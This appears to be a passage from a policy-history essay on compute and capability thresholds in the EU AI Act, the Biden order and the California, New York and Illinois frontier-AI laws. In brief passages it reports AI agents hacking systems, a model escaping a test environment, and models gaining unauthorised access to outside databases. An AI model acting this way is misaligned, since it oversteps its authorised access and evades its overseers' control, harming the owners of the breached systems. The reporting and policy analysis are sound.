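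President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. The revocation removed the instruction on which the rule was based. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run compute-based reporting, but adds that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company tried to mislead. Outsiders could not have checked the reports because the bureau kept the companies' answers confidential.

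In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* reported that the administration was about to adopt much of what it had criticised. The order Trump signed that year replaced the compute threshold with a test of cyber abilities.

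## The EU AI Act

Less than six weeks after President Biden signed his executive order, negotiators in Brussels agreed on a law that likewise combined a capability-based definition with a compute figure for identifying the models that meet it. Unlike the order, the EU's AI Act is a statute, and its compute figure does not settle a model's status. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can apply the duties for systemic-risk models to a model below the threshold.

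### High-impact capabilities

The Act sets duties for every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It sets further duties for those "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is in this stricter group if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks. *Recital 111* of the same text defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the standard is relative, an unchanged model could meet it one year and fall short a few years later.

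The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and sets no score for measuring those capabilities directly. A recital describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. When the state of the art requires it, the Commission must update the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that the Parliament or the national governments can block. As of 27 July 2026, the Act still had the original threshold and no benchmark.

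The definition therefore changes with the technology, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. If the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year since December 2023, they now use about 64 times as much computing as they did then, and a model just above the threshold may be well behind the leading ones. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold. However, Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it.

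### One model above the line and one below

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations,

so the presumption applies. Under *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's edition, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing long in advance, so the Commission expects them to know before training ends, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers. If managers commit to the run on 1 March, the notice could be due by 15 March, before there is a model to test.

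With its notice, the company may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let the company base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The company might show that its model does no better on benchmarks than models from two years earlier. If it makes the argument before training ends, it can offer only forecasts. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company has only the duties that come with any general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy; otherwise, the stricter duties apply.

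Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold, so the model is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Read literally, Article 52 still requires the company to notify the Commission if the model has them, because compute is only one way of establishing such capabilities. But without an official benchmark, the company can't be sure when this duty applies.

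The Commission can also designate the smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* sets out. They begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute, and later include the model's inputs and outputs, results in capability evaluations, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

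Suppose the company trained this model partly on a much larger model's answers, it matches the leading models in tests of hacking ability, and 15,000 European businesses use it. The Commission would have a strong case for designating it. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gave new reasons.

Models below the threshold deserve this attention because developers can improve them after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements, such as fine-tuning, can raise a model's abilities by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute count. Even a fivefold gain would make a model trained with 2.7 × 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 1.35 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

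The Act's trigger is based on capability, but in practice it relies mostly on training compute. It presumes that a model above a compute threshold meets the capability test. The company can contest that presumption, whereas Biden's order gave companies above its compute limit no comparable right.

### From intended use to tiers

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no such threshold. It classified AI systems by intended purpose, so a program for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter wasn't. When ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, legislators had to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into a law designed for particular uses, as Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount in a history of AI definitions for Aspen Digital, a policy organisation.

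In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of all foundation models, regardless of size, with no compute threshold. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks and show, through methods such as model evaluation with independent experts, that their models performed safely and predictably.

Spain, which then chaired the Council of national governments, suggested tiered rules in October. All foundation models would have basic transparency duties. "Very capable" ones, with abilities beyond the state of the art, would also undergo regular testing by outsiders. General-purpose systems with very many users would form a separate tier. Press reports put its threshold at 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

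France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November, arguing that the danger lay in how AI is used rather than in the technology. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They also worried about burdening new European companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied against binding rules for their models.

Lenhart and colleagues credit the Commission with presenting the tiered approach that put heavier burdens on models with high-impact capabilities. Negotiators agreed on a tiered text on 8 December 2023. The Parliament kept binding duties, and the reluctant governments got a code of practice as a way to meet those duties.

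It is harder to say who chose 10^25. The recital gives a reason for using compute but not for the exponent. The Commission's questions and answers say that the threshold is meant to cover the most advanced models, and that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released nine months before the deal, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. By that estimate, a threshold of 10^25 covered the best-known model of the time, while 10^26 would have excluded it. Whoever advised the negotiators, they had little choice if they wanted a round number that covered existing models.

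AI safety researchers had promoted the general idea. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had lobbied since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. The Future Society, a think tank, published a proposal for tiers in September 2023, a month before Spain's. The negotiators also had an official precedent in Biden's order, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. RAND had helped with that order, so some of the researchers' influence on the Act may have come through it. The dates fit this account, but they would also fit if European officials had simply read the order.

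### What officials already had

The legal procedure around the compute threshold has a much clearer source than the number itself, and it comes from competition law rather than AI safety. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeepers", the largest technology platforms. Its method for identifying them is almost the same as the one in Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act.

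| Step | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion in words | Significant impact on the EU market, an important gateway between businesses and customers, and an entrenched position | High-impact capabilities |
| Presumption | €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users | More than 10^25 training operations |
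| Time to notify | Two months | Two weeks |
| Company's reply | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception | The same phrase |
| Designation below the line | After a market investigation | Using the criteria in Annex XIII |

The shared wording makes coincidence very unlikely, and the figure of 10,000 business users also appears in Annex XIII. Commission officials were already using both kinds of exception. In September 2023 they accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not gatekeeper services, although all three met the thresholds. In April 2024 they designated Apple's iPad operating system as a gatekeeper service even though it did not meet them.

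The Digital Services Act of 2022 places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. They must reduce the "systemic risks" they find in their risk assessments and pay for a yearly independent audit, and officials don't have to show beforehand that a site is harmful. The AI Act borrowed the term "systemic risk" and the sequence of a count followed by an assessment. It doesn't set a fixed threshold for end users, whose number is only one of the factors in Annex XIII.

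Something closer to a capability evaluation came from product-safety law. European manufacturers of goods such as medical devices must assess their products against legal requirements before selling them, and an outside body checks the assessment for riskier products. The Commission's 2021 proposal extended this approach to high-risk AI. Developers would have to test a system before sale against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and any remaining risk would have to be acceptable.

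That draft came more than two years before Anthropic's first scaling policy. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the historical claim, because officials from the product safety tradition had written test thresholds into an AI law before researchers designed if-then commitments. A defender can answer that these thresholds depended on a system's intended purpose. A company can decide how accurate a program for ranking job applicants must be, but it can't set thresholds this way for a model that people may use for anything. The researchers' contribution was to specify which abilities of a general-purpose model to test, whatever its maker intended.

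### The evaluation duty and the Code of Practice

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The duty to mitigate is general, and the article doesn't specify which test results are too dangerous or what a company must do if it gets one.

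The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific than the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

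A signatory has to write a Safety and Security Framework, which is in effect a frontier safety policy. The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It also describes the safeguards each tier would require and sets criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough, with a margin for error.

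A company might define two tiers of cyberattack capability. A first-tier model can help an amateur exploit known software flaws, while a second-tier model can find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended network on its own. Under the company's Framework, a second-tier model needs strict checks on users and strong protection against theft. If tests put a new model in this tier, the company can go ahead only if the safeguards are ready and the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria. Otherwise, the Code requires it to reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, or withdraw it if it is already on sale.

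Under the Code, a test result triggers escalation, but the company chooses which result does so. A company that defined its second tier leniently could release a model that a stricter competitor would hold back. This choice is somewhat limited because the company must justify its tiers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Much of this resembles policies that companies had already written. The Code provides for lighter tests at "trigger points" that a company may define by time, training compute or stage of development, much as Anthropic scheduled its tests by time and effective compute. The Code's rule for risks that fail the acceptance criteria resembles the promise companies made at Seoul, but the Code is stricter than the Seoul text in requiring capability tiers for the four specified risks.

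The Code's authorship is stronger evidence of influence than these similarities. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on AI safety, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. AI safety researchers therefore helped write the part of the European rules that most clearly makes a company's next step depend on a capability evaluation.

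Other parts of the Code come from older practice. The Code requires companies to divide responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Acceptance criteria, such as the British nuclear thresholds, are also a standard tool of industrial risk management. The Code combines them with tiers based on what an AI model can do.

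A signatory to the Code has less freedom than a company with only its own policy. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its commitment to pause by rewriting a document it controlled. If a signatory stops following the Code, Article 55 still applies to it.

### Smaller models, modified models and the search for a better measure

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a lower threshold of 10^23 training operations. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training exceeded that threshold and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. By the usual formula, training a model with a billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly this many operations. The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, and a versatile model below it can be.

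Under another rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* notes that the guidelines give indicative criteria on this point, not an exhaustive method. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the threshold for systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning at 1 per cent of the original compute would fall far below that, even if it removed the model's safeguards or made it much better at hacking. The most that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 for fine-tuning such models was about 14 per cent of the original compute. Developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the rule may matter more now.

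A capability test would catch a modification that takes little compute but has serious effects, and the Commission has been looking for such a test. Its Joint Research Centre published six reports on model capabilities, categories and risk evaluation, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. In early 2026, however, the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal document covered in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from the same document that the Commission had postponed, among other work, the criteria for designating models with systemic risk.

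Lenhart and colleagues suggest that compute is hard to replace because developers already know how much they used, whereas their knowledge of a model's abilities depends on how hard they look. A company that would rather avoid the stricter duties has a reason not to look very hard. But a compute threshold also gives developers a reason to design models that fall just below it. Lenhart and colleagues also argue that harms such as misinformation and biased output don't depend on how much compute a developer used.

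As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII, accepted any argument against the presumption, or published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. Companies may have argued against the presumption in private. The compute threshold is the only part of the entry trigger that has had a publicly visible effect.

### Enforcement since August 2026

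The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, order safeguards, and test, restrict or recall models. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

One of these powers is an escalation trigger within the Act. Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Because the regulator runs the test, the company can't choose a convenient threshold. But the Commission also decides what counts as serious, and it may choose not to act. This is closer to the powers to restrict chemicals under REACH than to the fertiliser test, where a stated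 measurement changes the limit automatically.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if those fall short. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

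By then the Commission was dealing with a more urgent case, a set of hacking incidents that involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It was already talking to both companies about them in July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September a spokesman told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By October it faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. It was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

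The incidents have exposed a gap that neither kind of threshold addresses. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development, and according to the Commission's questions and answers, this duty begins before release. If the narrower reading of the Act is right, a developer could know that a model is far above 10^25 operations, and have test results showing that it can break into other companies' networks, yet have few obligations to the Commission until it puts the model on the market.

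## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Two months after negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, a California state senator introduced a bill that relied more on tests than either the Act or Biden's order. Within five months, legislators had removed most of the bill's reliance on tests but kept its compute threshold. The law California finally passed in 2025 required the largest developers to write their own capability thresholds, and New York and Illinois followed its example.

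SB 1047 was a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. An analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic policy. The Center for AI Safety is clearly among the AI safety researchers the historical claim refers to, so the bill is a good record of what such people supported when they could influence a law.

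### SB 1047 as introduced

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It also covered models that could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks, and models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. As training methods improved, the benchmark clause would have reached smaller training runs.

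SB 1047 used the same compute figure as Biden's order, and its definition of a large computing cluster used the same processing and network speeds. However, Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the bill did not require the machines to be in a single data centre.

Test results could also release a model from the bill's main duties. The bill defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to make certain harms significantly easier to cause. These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer could make this determination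 if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe. It then had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

A developer that couldn't make the determination had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. After training, the developer had to test the model, and could make the determination then if the results ruled out a hazardous capability.

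If a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and it does as well on benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26, the bill covers it, even though the company used less than half the threshold. The bill also covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that its developer expects to do worse on every relevant benchmark than an older, harmless model, but the developer can certify that the new model is safe and avoid the main duties.

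The bill made legal duties depend on a finding about a model's capabilities, but left the developer to choose the tests and say which results would support that finding. The developer's protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to allow for a margin of safety and for abilities that outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning the model. Anthropic's scaling policy, published less than five months earlier, had a safety buffer and a similar rule about fine-tuning.

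### How the bill lost its tests

The benchmark clause was still in the bill when the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysed it that spring. In early June Wiener removed the clause and added a second condition to the compute threshold: the computing had to cost more than $100 million at average market prices.

Wiener made these changes because industry groups feared that the clause would eventually cover smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, issued a statement objecting to a threshold based on "undefined benchmarks", which THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted in August. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that startups were lobbying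 to limit or kill the bill in the same week as the amendment. Wiener told a public meeting that he was "not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

The cost condition had an effect that is easy to miss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, explained it in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Jack Clark of Anthropic had roughly estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys

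(100 ÷ 70) × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations,

so the real threshold was already about 40 per cent higher than the one in the text. If the price of computing halved, it would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. The February bill would have covered smaller training runs as methods improved, whereas the June bill would have covered only larger ones as computing became cheaper.

The $100 million condition did not satisfy opponents. In an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Anjney Midha argued that the condition had the same basic flaw as the compute threshold, because both were ways of regulating models instead of their misuse.

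Two weeks later, legislators removed the exemption for safe models, which they had by then renamed the "limited duty exemption". The Assembly committee had proposed abolishing it for two reasons. First, it cited the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that the exemption was a "catch-22", because developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it but could not test it until it was trained. Second, the committee thought the bill assumed that advanced models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, and so saw little sense in fully exempting some of them.

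The Chamber's complaint was fair about the first decision but overstated. A developer that couldn't rule out a hazardous capability in advance could still train the model if it took the required precautions, and could seek the exemption afterwards. Mowshowitz thought the exemption was a good way to spare harmless models and that critics had misrepresented it. But the timing problem was real, and the US Commerce Department faced the same one when it wanted six months' notice of large training runs.

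The committee understood the limits of counting operations. The bill transferred responsibility for a model to anyone who fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the main threshold. The committee compared this with leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million of that total. The committee responded by letting a new state agency adjust the compute figures from 2027. The agency could not change the $100 million condition, so if the cost of 10^26 operations fell to $40 million, the bill would not cover models of that size, however dangerous they were. In August legislators also set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, according to Safe Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

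The developer of a covered model still had to assess before release whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The committee had strengthened this ban, which in the earlier text told developers only to "refrain" from such a release. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the sponsors, said that the required safeguards would be proportional to the risk a company found. The assessment was therefore an escalation trigger, but a loose one, since the bill gave no score or procedure for deciding when a risk became unreasonable.

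### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he described a choice between whether to base the threshold on cost and computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, and that a law covering only large models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model operated in a high-risk setting or involved critical decisions or sensitive data.

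The objection about a model's actual risks points to testing models, while the objection about the setting points to regulating uses, as the European Commission first proposed in 2021. The February benchmark clause would have addressed part of the complaint about smaller models, but it would not have covered a narrow model that was good only at designing toxins. Newsom was therefore partly objecting to a gap that Wiener had widened at the industry's request.

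Newsom's veto message is modest evidence that officials could want capability-based rules without the safety groups' influence, since he was rejecting a bill those groups had sponsored. But the message came a year after the first frontier safety policy and cited the US AI Safety Institute's work, so he had not come to the idea in isolation. The next month, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in reply that, without a compute threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model. Like Heim and Koessler, it favoured using compute only as a first filter.

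Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), compares four kinds of threshold:

| Kind | Example for AI | Precedent in other law | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Employers with at most 10 workers need not keep certain injury records | Before training |
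| Cost | Training compute | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, by laboratory test | After development |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU platforms with 45 million monthly users have extra duties | After release |

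The report recommends starting from the rule's purpose, and suggests that evaluation results may be the right basis for a rule meant to prevent people from misusing dangerous capabilities. The practical considerations it lists do not all favour compute. A developer can estimate compute early, and the methods for measuring it are fairly well established. But outsiders can repeat a test on a finished model, while checking a compute figure requires monitoring the developer's computers. The report points to earlier AI regulation in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether a rule covered them and many concluded that it didn't.

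The working group advised against basing rules on general measures of a company's size, because such rules could miss a small company with an influential model, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch large firms that were only experimenting with AI. The group also concluded that legislators should not use training compute alone. Its example of lead in children's products is another case in which a test result decides whether a product is legal.

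### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee added the duty to publish capability thresholds in July 2025, in a set of changes based on the working group's report. The committee also added a yearly audit from 2030 and a $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups.

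The July bill would have let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered, and the committee noted that a new definition could rely on model capabilities. Legislators later removed that power. According to a later analysis by the same committee, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold, which reached $500 million in the final text. California twice considered using capability to determine which models a law covers, and both times dropped the idea under pressure from opponents.

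Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

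Under this law, two companies that train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations can have different duties. A company with revenue of $300 million must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. A company with revenue of $600 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it releases the model. Revenue therefore triggers the extra duties, regardless of what the model can do. A company with revenue of $100 billion and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties.

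The law addresses capability through the framework, in which a large developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The developer must also describe how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews them before it releases the model or uses it extensively within the company. The law does not specify a test, a score or a safeguard.

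Its force comes from the duty to comply. Suppose a company's framework states that the company will not release a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended network until certain protections are in place. If the company's tests show that a model can do this and it releases the model without those protections, it has broken its own rule. The California Legislature's analysis of the final bill puts the penalty for failing to comply with a framework at up to $1 million per violation. A rival could promise only to weigh test results along with other evidence, and a breach of that promise would be much harder to show.

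California requires large developers to have something like an escalation trigger but lets them set it themselves. Even this requirement is loosely worded, because a developer must describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have similar freedom, but they must justify their tiers to the AI Office.

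This design comes from developers' voluntary commitments. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies" them, and the law describes published frameworks as an established industry practice. That practice began with Anthropic's 2023 policy.

In the law, the legislature also acknowledged that the compute threshold leaves out models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, that may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which are below the threshold and which US government testers found far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

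From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple it is to decide this, and whether outsiders can check the decision. These criteria resemble the working group's three practical considerations. The first two favour compute over testing, so the department would need a strong reason to recommend a capability threshold.

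### New York and Illinois

Few other states tried to regulate catastrophic risks. MultiState (2025) tracked 1,102 state bills related to AI that year and counted about a dozen on AI safety, in nine states. New York's RAISE Act was the most important of them outside California, and it changed in a similar way.

New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025 with much of SB 1047's structure. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The larger model had to be a frontier model, and the computing had to cost more than $5 million. At Clark's price, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold. The act could therefore cover some small but capable models based on how developers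 made them, without testing them. But the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a startup that distilled a single model would have had none. A covered company could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's. The amended version has no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and it identifies large developers by revenue instead of training costs. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a proposal in Congress, finds that the three states largely share definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk.

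| Text | Entry trigger | Evaluation duty | Escalation trigger | Who sets each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced | 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance | Test after training, unless already exempt | Main duties apply unless the developer can rule out a hazardous capability | State: compute figure and list of harms. Developer: tests and passing results |
| SB 1047 as vetoed | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Assess before release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | State: figures and general standard. Developer: tests |
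| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Large developers assess models under their own frameworks | Revenue above $500 million; then the thresholds in the framework | State: compute and revenue. Developer: capability thresholds and safeguards |
| RAISE Act as passed | 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a distilled model costing over $5 million | Test and keep detailed records | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | State: figures and general standard. Developer: tests |
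| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

The remaining differences are mostly about enforcement. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states also allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations and require large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state.

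Illinois's audits could make companies' thresholds more meaningful. If the audits resemble those that California's legislators dropped, an outsider will check each year whether a developer followed its own framework. That would discourage companies from ignoring inconvenient test results, but it would do less to address weak thresholds. Illinois also has no licensing system for auditors.

### The first year of SB 53

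California's law, SB 53, was the only one of the three in force in 2026; the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. The best early assessment is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the 2025 expert report. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons for them, and the state checks what they disclose. It also notes that during the law's first year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

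Carnegie's team says California still has to decide which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Compute and revenue figures have not settled that first question, even for people who support the law. The team also wants California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Without that capacity, officials have to rely on a developer's account of whether a model has crossed the threshold the developer set.

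Under SB 53, California can hold a company to its current framework but can't stop the company from replacing it with a weaker one. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a weaker policy.

Officials have published little evidence of their own so far. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and must issue anonymised summaries of them from January 2027. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due the same month.

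### What the sponsors' ties imply

The first draft of SB 1047 already used compute as the main entry trigger, so AI safety groups did not favour tests and leave compute thresholds to officials. The people who removed the benchmark clause did not have a background in export control or chemical safety. Developers and their trade groups wanted to know in advance whether the law would apply to them, and Wiener wanted to reassure startups. These motives are a better explanation for why the compute threshold survived than officials' habits of thought.

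The sponsors' ties matter more for the duties the bills impose. Both of Wiener's bills asked developers to identify dangerous capabilities, test for them and respond to the results, as the researchers' scaling policies did. This is limited support for the weak version of the claim, because sponsorship doesn't show who drafted a clause. The Assembly committee added the capability thresholds to SB 53 and credited the governor's working group, which had drawn on precedents ranging from workplace safety to lead in toys.

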